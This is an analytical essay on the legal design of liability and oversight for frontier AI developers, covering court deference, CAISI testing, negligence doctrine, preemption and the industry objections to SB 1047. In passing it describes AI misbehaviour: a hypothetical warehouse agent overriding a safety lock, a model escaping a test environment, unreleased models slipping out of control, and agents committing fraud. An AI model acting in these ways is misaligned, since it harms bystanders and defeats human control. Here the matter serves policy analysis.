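A right to go to court may not help much if judges defer to the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) summarises the court's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. One judge dissented, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, three days before its draft leaked. Anthropic's experience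 in court may help explain the words "without deference".

The danger of abuse justifies an independent judge, but the judge doesn't necessarily have to rule before the government can act. Suppose a court needs 20 days to decide, wrongly blocking a safe model costs the developer and its users $20 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model available causes expected harm of $100 million a day. The totals are $400 million and $2 billion, so letting officials block first does less damage on average if they are right more than one time in six. This calculation leaves out the harm done by an administration that uses the power to threaten its critics, which could be large. A strict deadline for the hearing matters whoever acts first, because a faster court would reduce both losses.

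*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino compared the court's role to its role in urgent workplace safety and chemical risk cases. He argued that the power to halt a model needed a guard against abuse, but that the burden of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

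Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The comparison with workplace safety also supports faster action than Anthropic's critics found in the draft. Under federal workplace law, the labor secretary has to petition a court, but the judge can issue a temporary order before the employer hears of the case. A drafter who wants a judge to act first could copy that procedure. A drafter who wants officials to act first could make their order lapse after ten days unless a judge extends it, and still require the government to prove the danger.

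Cimino's account also differs from the reported text. Cimino wrote that an independent evaluator's assessment was meant to support the department's request, but under the draft the court must not defer to evaluators. Cimino also said that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls, but the draft bars other agencies from suspending a model. A revised text would have to make clear whether a secretary could still issue an order like the one in June. Cimino promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, but offered only further discussion of the blocking power.

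### Amodei's November outline

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and wider controls on the pace of frontier development. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the essay, companies would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they licensed would then examine it for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks.

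The outline differs greatly from the October draft. The government could block training runs as well as releases. Parekh thinks it could do so even without an imminent risk, which would come close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. A qualified agency would also stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Complying with the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

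The November principles are closer to the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Khan compares that framework to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The principles also fit Shavell's analysis better than the October draft, since they combine regulation before harm with liability afterwards. But an outline can leave out the details that made the October draft weak, such as the burden of proof and how much a judge should defer to the agency. Until Anthropic turns the principles into a bill, the October draft remains its only detailed proposal on those points.

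### Can the Commerce Department judge reasonable care?

CAISI has so far tested models by agreement with their developers. The Great American AI Act would have given it a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. One political reason to expand an existing office is that the White House told Congress in March 2026 not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

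If half of the $100 million a year went on staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, CAISI could employ 125 people, or 25 for each of five frontier labs. That might be enough to test every major release for dangers such as helping novices make a pathogen. But to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, the enforcer also has to apply the Hand formula to the precautions the developer omitted. That takes engineers who have built such safeguards, and frontier labs can pay them far more than $400,000.

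Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. A statute could extend the deadline whenever the developer was late in providing access or information. Khan also suggests that, with so few labs, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a private auditing industry that has yet to develop.

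Examiners working inside the companies would give the agency much better information. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. An examiner could see such an incident in the company's records without waiting for a report. If a developer planned to launch without a necessary filter, the examiner could ask for the reason while there was still time to install it, and the answer would be evidence if the case reached court. Examiners from the same agency could also compare precautions across companies, which an outside plaintiff can rarely do.

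Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site. Its recent history shows that access is of limited use if the agency discourages examiners from acting on what they see. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 US banking regulators restricted supervisory warnings to focus them on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. By October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee was asking them to drop the limits, which might obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

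A similar restriction would do more damage at a frontier lab, where a skipped test or an unanswered warning may be the only sign of trouble before a catastrophe. Examiners who share an office with the company's staff for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. A statute could reduce both problems by rotating examiners between companies and giving each examiner the right to send a written warning to the company's board and the agency, which would both have a few days to reply.

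## Fitting the duty to tort law and state law

A person injured by a frontier model may already have a negligence claim under state law. A new statutory duty can leave that claim unchanged, make it easier to prove, give the developer a defence to it, or abolish it. If the statute doesn't make clear which of these it does, judges will have to decide.

The table compares two versions of a hypothetical case in which an AI agent running a warehouse's machinery overrides a safety lock, and a conveyor crushes a worker's hand. In both, a statute requires developers to test agents for this behaviour before release. In the first version, the developer skipped the test. In the second, the developer ran the test and the agent passed, but the developer left out a cheap safeguard that would have kept the agent away from the lock.

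| How the statute treats negligence claims | Developer skipped the test | Developer ran the test but omitted the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | She must prove carelessness and can use the skipped test as evidence | She must prove carelessness, and the developer can use the test as evidence |
| Negligence per se | The skipped test establishes carelessness unless the developer has a valid excuse | Same as under a savings clause |
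| Compliance defence | Same as under a savings clause | She loses |
| Replacement | She has only the remedies in the statute, if any | She probably has no remedy |

A negligence claim would still fail for lack of causation if the agent would have passed the test that the developer skipped.

### Adding to a negligence claim

A savings clause lets the worker sue for negligence as before, alongside any claim the statute creates. The AI LEAD Act would similarly preserve state law except where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake Andersson.

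Negligence per se helps the plaintiff more. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety statute counts as a failure to take reasonable care if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied it to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights required by statute. In 1939, the same court excused two pedestrians who had walked on the wrong side of a highway, because traffic was much heavier on the side the statute prescribed. In some states, breaking a statute is only evidence of negligence.

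The statute also has to concern the conduct that caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) explains that the court would not infer carelessness from the missing licence alone. Much of today's frontier AI law imposes duties similar to the licensing requirement. A large developer that publishes no safety framework violates California's SB 53, but that failure did not cause the worker's crushed hand. A duty to run a particular test would help her case far more.

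A general duty of care would add almost nothing to negligence per se, the doctrine that treats violating a statute as negligence. To show that a developer violated a statute requiring reasonable care, a plaintiff would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care, which ordinary negligence already requires. The statute would still help by establishing that the developer owed the plaintiff a duty. A drafter who wants to spare victims from having to prove a lack of reasonable care has to add specific obligations and provide that violating one counts as negligence. The AI LEAD Act has a clause of this kind. According to Leake Andersson, it would treat an AI product that violates a safety statute as defective, for lack of adequate warnings, with respect to the risks the statute addresses.

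### Giving a defence to developers that comply

AI companies often ask for official standards in the hope that compliance will protect them from lawsuits, but existing law mostly doesn't offer that protection. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms and found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case. A statute sets a minimum, so a jury could still blame the warehouse agent's developer for omitting the cheap safeguard. Compliance generally protects a company from liability only when a legislature expressly provides for it.

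Courts have particular reason to be cautious about AI standards. Standards are usually respected because they reflect what an industry has learned from years of accidents, but AI standards are appearing before the industry has that experience.

Legislators can make the shield weaker or stronger. Colorado's repealed AI Act gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which is weaker than a complete defence that would end the case. Another proposal would let developers opt in to oversight by licensed private bodies that apply a heightened standard of care, in return for protection from liability when users misuse their models. If the conditions for any of these protections require less than reasonable care, the statute lowers the standard for every company that meets them.

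### The Illinois shield that OpenAI backed

Illinois's SB 3444 had very weak conditions. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harm if it

- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release;
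- had published a transparency report when it released the model.

Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so a merely careless developer would have kept its immunity. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill did not require them to be adequate. A developer could promise to monitor its model for misuse, stop monitoring after release, and still claim immunity. A company with a similar protocol could qualify for immunity by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, whatever the agency found.

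The shield also made liability fall as harm rose, because it covered only critical harm. Suppose each death leads to $5 million in damages. A careless developer whose model enabled a chemical attack could owe $495 million if the attack killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but would owe nothing if it killed 100.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law does not usually require people harmed by highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable when their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death.

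OpenAI defended SB 3444 by saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. In a statement to Fortune in mid-April, the company stressed transparency, penalties for noncompliance and a future national framework. According to Munis, it did not mention immunity in the statement. Experts had told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. It did not become law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead in July.

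### Why Ramakrishnan would build on negligence

The value of a savings clause depends on the strength of the claim it preserves. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence, with some changes, is a better basis for AI liability than the alternatives. Frontier models do so many things that rules designed for one kind of business fit them badly. A general duty to take reasonable care also covers a company that carelessly lets thieves steal its model, supplies a dangerous model to the wrong customer, or loses control of one during internal testing.

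Products liability covers only some of these cases, and it may also lead a jury to focus on the wrong things. It centers on the finished product and its consumers' interests. But much of the care in AI development lies in procedures such as testing and security, and the people in greatest danger may never have used the model.

Another alternative is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work. It would make a developer pay for its model's "negligence", but a court would need something to compare the model with. If nearly all doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model largely with itself. If an AI assistant that runs a whole house burns it down, no human profession is an obvious comparison. Under ordinary negligence law, the court can avoid this problem by examining what the developer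 did.

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability because negligence takes into account the benefits that models bring to outsiders. But Ramakrishnan has reservations, because negligence law leaves some victims without a remedy and can make others spend heavily to prove an obvious failure.

### Extending the duty to fraud and emotional harm

Ramakrishnan calls the lack of any remedy a "remedial black hole". Its victims include the stranger defrauded by an AI agent and an innocent customer whom a shop's security agent wrongly locks inside. Most courts protect people against deliberate false imprisonment but not against careless conduct that leads to it.

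Extending the duty to all economic and emotional harm would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users described their grief as if a person had died. A general duty to avoid emotional distress might make a company liable for retiring an old model, and a programming teacher might also be liable for a student's crimes under a general duty to avoid enabling fraud.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. An intentional tort is a deliberate civil wrong, such as deceit. The duty would not cover grief over a retired model, but it would cover fraud by an AI agent, as well as an AI's sexual conversations with a child if they were outrageous enough. Because the duty would only require reasonable care, a developer that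 had tested and trained its agent properly would not be liable.

The best support for this in case law is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud, although the loss was purely economic. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is at least as closely responsible for its AI agent as an employer is for an employee, since the developer made the agent and did not merely hire it.

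The comparison works best when a developer's own tests have shown that a model deceives people, so courts would also have to treat a failure to test as careless.

Ramakrishnan's other arguments are weaker. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and he suggests that courts might hold them to those promises, though he recognises that a victim would struggle to show she had relied on any of them. A legislature doesn't need this argument, because it can write the narrower duty into a statute.

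#### Proving carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan's second change concerns evidence. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family could take its case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour, but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

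Negligence law already allows a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. The proposed inference would be especially useful against AI developers because independent experts are scarce. Many people who test frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Testing organisations also rely on developers for access. Without the inference, a family that can't find an expert witness might have to accept a low settlement or drop the case.

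The weakness is that frontier models sometimes behave badly even when developers take every known precaution. If juries routinely inferred carelessness from bad behaviour, the rule would come close to strict liability. The milder version seems better for a statute because it lets the family reach a jury without shifting the burden of proof.

### How much care would courts expect?

Bryan Choi, a law professor who has long argued for applying negligence to software, favours negligence for AI because it directs attention to the people who build the systems. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he explains that ignorance of a common technique would not excuse a developer, but that a developer would not have to adopt every new research result. If another company had retrained a developer's model so that it behaved very differently, the original developer could plausibly argue that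 the harm was unforeseeable. Blaming the model for acting unpredictably would be a much weaker defence, since the developer had released an unpredictable system without proper controls.

Choi doubts that "reasonable care" works well where experts disagree deeply about good practice, and suggests borrowing the standard for doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, a doctor is usually negligent only if she departs from an established custom of the profession, and she can avoid liability by following a respectable minority school. Developers could then use different safety methods without a jury having to decide which is best, and courts could still hold them liable for practices that no expert would defend.

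A professional standard of care, based on custom, would suit a large profession with many independent members better than it suits frontier AI. Frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so the standard would let them set their own legal duty. Hurwitz and Lu add that courts mostly apply the professional standard to self-regulating professions, whose members can also lose their licences. AI engineers need no licence, so they don't face that penalty.

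Differences between state laws add more uncertainty. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, examines what existing law would mean for developers whose models cause or enable large-scale harm. Its main findings, reproduced in the law blog post *AI Liability* (2024), include that the law varies significantly between states and that court rulings are hard to predict. If a cyberattack had victims in 20 states, courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same developer's conduct. A federal duty could remove much of that variation, though judges would still have to interpret it.

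### What the lawsuits have settled so far

The cases that might reduce this uncertainty concern chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son's suicide. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November.

*First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed that December, comes closest to the cases that frontier bills address, because the victim was not the chatbot's user. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT supported a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. A ruling on whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty would matter to anyone harmed by someone else's use of a model.

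These lawsuits have so far produced little case law. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan cites a ruling for only one of the suits he lists, *Garcia*.

Even verdicts in all these cases would leave large gaps in the law. A jury's view of how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager would provide little guidance on how thoroughly a developer should test whether its model could help someone misuse pathogens. Older cases may be more useful on model theft. Fathom notes that companies holding sensitive data have faced negligence claims for failing to install firewalls or ignoring known vulnerabilities. A court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that protected its model's weights poorly.

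### Should courts lead?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would give courts the main role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon" because it applies to software unless a law excludes it. Ball (2025) turned this approach into a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which states that tort law, with its duties of reasonable care, suits fast-changing technology better than static regulation or licensing.

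The draft creates no new right to sue. It calls for courts in common-law cases to consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control" over the system when it caused harm. Control requires both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system. A developer that had published its model's weights could argue that it had neither for a stranger's copy, but the draft creates no presumption for or against the developer.

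Ball combines this with disclosure rules. A company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, and companies with popular chatbots would have to publish a document describing how their models should behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules. A plaintiff could then compare what a developer promised with what it did, which would make negligence cases easier to argue.

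States would not be able to impose new obligations for three years on how developers build and release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. A state legislature could not require developers to design chatbots that avoid encouraging self-harm, but a judge could probably still find a developer careless for failing to do so. Catastrophic risk is not one of the four areas, so a state could apparently still enact a duty of care against catastrophes, as long as it did not include new disclosure rules.

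Ball's approach makes sense for harms that happen often enough for courts to learn from them, but much less sense for rare disasters. AI Frontiers says it is premature to rely heavily on tort law while the technology is so poorly understood.

Ramakrishnan has moved towards this view. In a 2024 newspaper article he argued for regulating AI mainly through tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In a 2026 article he concluded that such capabilities are now emerging and that the government or credible independent experts must be able to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

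Ramakrishnan also identifies ways liability can make matters worse. It can discourage developers from investigating dangers, and it may lead a company facing ruin to take larger risks. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion expects to lose a $20 billion lawsuit, which would wipe out its shareholders. If a rushed release has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion, it gives them the same chance of keeping $15 billion, and any further harm would fall mostly on other people.

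Legislators could reduce these problems by changing the remedies. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such evaluators or omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. Personal liability seems especially useful because the company's bankruptcy wouldn't shield directors from it, though few could pay more than a tiny part of the damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough without regulation before harm occurs.

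### What federal law would displace

Congress could preempt state law with or without creating a federal duty. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after deployment.

The draft's sponsors described its effect on state law as modest. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft would also displace California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks.

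Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks courts would read the clause much more broadly. The draft's definition of development included setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it was safe to deploy. Courts interpreting similar clauses have looked at what a state law does, to stop states from evading preemption through clever wording. In one case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from giving.

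By the same reasoning, a state law on how companies may use chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could realistically comply only by retraining the model. Bullock expects the draft to displace parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination act, and perhaps several states' laws protecting children from chatbots. He considers the loss of future laws a bigger problem, because between 2027 and 2029 states could not respond to new dangers from AI development, however serious. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum.

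Yet Bullock also makes a strong case for a national rule, arguing that only the federal government has the expertise and resources for complex regulation that involves national security. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock calls xAI's published framework "barebones", and California cannot realistically make the company disclose as much as its competitors do. The draft's minimum standards might have done so. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judges that it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

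Supporters of preemption also argue that one state's rules can affect everyone, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. Ball's draft warns that different state rules burden interstate commerce, especially for start-ups and open-source projects. The argument is strongest when states make incompatible demands. It is weaker for the existing frontier laws, whose transparency provisions Bullock describes as substantially identical. It is also weaker for duties of reasonable care, since a developer that meets the strictest version will usually satisfy the others.

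Bullock would support a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced state rules on those subjects and left other state laws alone. The FRONTIER Act made such an exchange easier to write by separating the frontier provisions from the rest of the June draft. Trahan's later revision would displace fewer state laws because it leaves stronger ones in place.

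The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Leake Andersson reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court. The order did not address state product liability law.

### Preempting statutes and preempting lawsuits

A federal law that overrides a state's AI statute does not necessarily stop the warehouse worker from suing for negligence. Four Supreme Court decisions show that whether it does depends on the federal law's wording and purpose.

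| Case | Injured person's complaint | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | A car had no driver's airbag | No, because federal rules deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of safety systems |
| *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) | A boat engine had no propeller guard | Yes, because a ban on state "law or regulation" did not cover common-law claims |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | A heart catheter burst | No, because a ban on different state "requirements" covered common-law duties |
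| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | A drug's label gave an inadequate warning | Yes, because federal approval of the label did not rule out a stronger warning |

The June draft's exemption for generally applicable laws would probably have preserved the worker's claim, since negligence law applies to every business. But a state statute requiring frontier developers to take reasonable care in training their models would probably have been suspended. Writing the duty into a state AI statute could make it more vulnerable to suspension than leaving it in the common law. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for AI agents would share features of both, because judges would create it but it would apply only to AI developers.

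Ball's draft is similarly uncertain. It lists the common law among the state powers worth preserving, but its exemption for general laws excludes any that impose obligations on how developers train or release models. A developer could argue that a verdict against careless training imposes such an obligation. The worker would reply that the draft suspends only a "law or regulation", the phrase that left the claim in *Sprietsma* intact.

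A federal drafter who wants to keep negligence claims should exempt them from preemption by name and provide that compliance with federal rules is no defence. Even that may not be enough. In *Geier*, the statute behind the airbag rules had such a clause, but the claim still failed because it conflicted with the rules' purpose. The drafter should therefore also state that the federal rules are minimum standards and that Congress does not intend to guarantee developers a choice of safeguards.

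## Industry objections and the veto of SB 1047

Most of the industry's arguments against a duty of care for frontier developers date from the 2024 fight over SB 1047, when companies, members of Congress and scientists wrote public letters for and against the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

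Scientists also disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, opposed it, and Bengio (2024) replied to her in *Fortune*. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for their employers to test for severe harms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

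Some of the best-known letters were written before the August 2024 amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and narrowed the fines. Several of their complaints therefore concern clauses that were not in the final bill.

### Regulating uses instead of models

The technology trade group NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations told Newsom that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate "model development instead of misuse". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that federal law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or launch a large cyberattack, so a law aimed at the technology would add little benefit. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight members of Congress, preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons.

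Criminal penalties deter people who fear prison and expect to be caught, but they do much less to deter someone willing to die in an attack. Suppose one in a million of a model's 200 million users wants help with a weapon. The police would have to find 200 people before any of them succeeded, whereas the developer could train one model to refuse them all. Controls on laboratory equipment would help against biological attacks, but a cyberattack needs only a computer. There is also no user to punish if a model breaks out of a test environment by itself.

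The objection is much stronger when the harm depends on the setting, as when an employer uses a model to reject job applicants unfairly. But a duty of care for frontier developers can coexist with laws on such uses. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), written by the bill's author, lists nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions.

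NetChoice's letter also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. It cited research concluding that language models could not acquire new skills independently and so posed no existential threat. But a model can help a person make a weapon without learning anything independently. The lack of a past catastrophe bears on how likely one is, but it is not a reason to put off legislating until one happens.

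### Foreseeing what users will do

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and holding them automatically liable if somebody did. It gave the example of a stranger who further trains a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The Chamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of misuse.

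Under the Hand formula, a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost can release a model even if some danger remains. The words "guarantee" and "automatically liable" describe strict liability, which SB 1047 did not impose.

The engine comparison also leaves out how much a developer can see and control. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, while an engine maker doesn't learn where its customers drive. Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, told Newsom that measures by model developers could greatly reduce misuse by others. The comparison is fairer for open-weight models after their release.

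A developer also doesn't have to predict which user will do harm. A bank can't tell which new customer will launder money, but it knows that some will try and can look for the usual signs. Similarly, a developer can foresee that some users will ask for help with pathogens, so it can test how its model responds. The Chamber's example of a stranger who trains the model on weapons data is a harder case, and a developer with no reason to expect such training should have a defence.

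### Hindsight

Andreessen Horowitz complained in its letter that the bill gave no guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant, short of certainty. The firm accepted that courts would eventually define the term, but said developers would be afraid to innovate in the meantime. The switch to "reasonable care", a familiar legal term, answered part of this complaint but left a problem that affects all negligence law. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If a developer's staff recorded 400 possible dangers before a release and terrorists later exploited one of them, that entry may look in court like a warning that any sensible company would have acted on.

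A statute can reduce hindsight bias by telling courts to judge the developer on what it knew or should have known at the time. Written safety protocols also help, because they record the developer's reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. A protocol that explains why a particular danger seemed less urgent than others gives an honest company a good defence.

Enforcement before harm occurs avoids hindsight bias, because there is no accident to look back on. A company that fears this bias has some reason to prefer an official who examines its precautions before release to a jury that examines them after a disaster. Yet enforcement before harm was the part of SB 1047 that Anthropic worked hardest to remove.

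A related objection came from Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who wrote that nobody yet had the standardised tests a developer would need to confirm that its model could cause a critical harm. Wiener replied that NIST had just published detailed draft guidance, and that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating. Both were partly right. Immature tests are a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a duty of reasonable care requires only the best that is practicable at the time. In August 2024, Anthropic thought best practices might be established well enough for more prescriptive rules in as little as two or three years, the first of which marks passed in August 2026.

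Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the certification requirement was more persuasive. The July text required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and the firm predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. Wiener (2024) had already replied to the firm and Y Combinator, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly lying and does not cover honest mistakes. That is correct, but a cautious executive might still over-report. The August amendments dropped the perjury penalty. A drafter could discourage long lists by asking developers to rank the few most serious risks and explain what they did about each.

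### Small firms and open research

Wiener replied to the start-ups that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called that threshold "largely meaningless", because several start-ups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a start-up can spend that money on many experiments and several models without spending $100 million on any one model.

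The firm also predicted that the computing thresholds would soon cover many start-ups, because the computing used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about 20 months. But in May 2026, about 21 months after the letter, Epoch AI placed only three models above 10²⁶, all from xAI or OpenAI, so there is no sign that the threshold has covered many small firms.

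The indirect effects are a more serious concern, because many small companies build products on models that larger ones develop. Lofgren feared for open-weight models and argued that no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could shut it down at any time. Mozilla (2024) and two open-source AI groups, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, wrote to Wiener and Newsom about the bill's effects on open-source work.

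Wiener replied to Lofgren that the shutdown rule applied only while a model was in its developer's possession, so companies that ran their own copies would keep them. A start-up that rents access to a model would still depend on the developer, as it already does. For example, Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 after a government order, and no shutdown rule was involved.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that a law that applied only to a few large companies might help those companies, since they would have the most influence over how officials applied it. That concern is a good reason to give smaller developers and outside researchers a formal role in writing guidance, but it does little to justify exempting the large companies.

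### What happened when implant suppliers faced lawsuits

The best evidence that liability for a supplier can harm the businesses it supplies comes from medicine. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each containing about five cents' worth of polymer from DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses, 1,605 people, then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from selling the material. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

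DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did other large suppliers, some of which were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. The shortage affected products unconnected to the original failures, such as heart valves.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new inventions using US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared categories consisting mostly of implants with other categories, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices.

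Galasso and Luo tested whether patients' fear of implants might also have caused the fall in implant patenting, and found no significant drop in hospital procedures that used implants. They also found that implant patenting fell significantly more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign polymers. Applications to market new implants fell too. But the lawsuits had no significant effect on polymer patenting, probably because suppliers earned nearly all their money from other industries. The version published in an economics journal, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), also reports harm to implant makers but not to polymer research.

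In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for medical implants from liability if what they supply is not defective and they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Four or five years later, implant patenting had recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also found new materials and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs.

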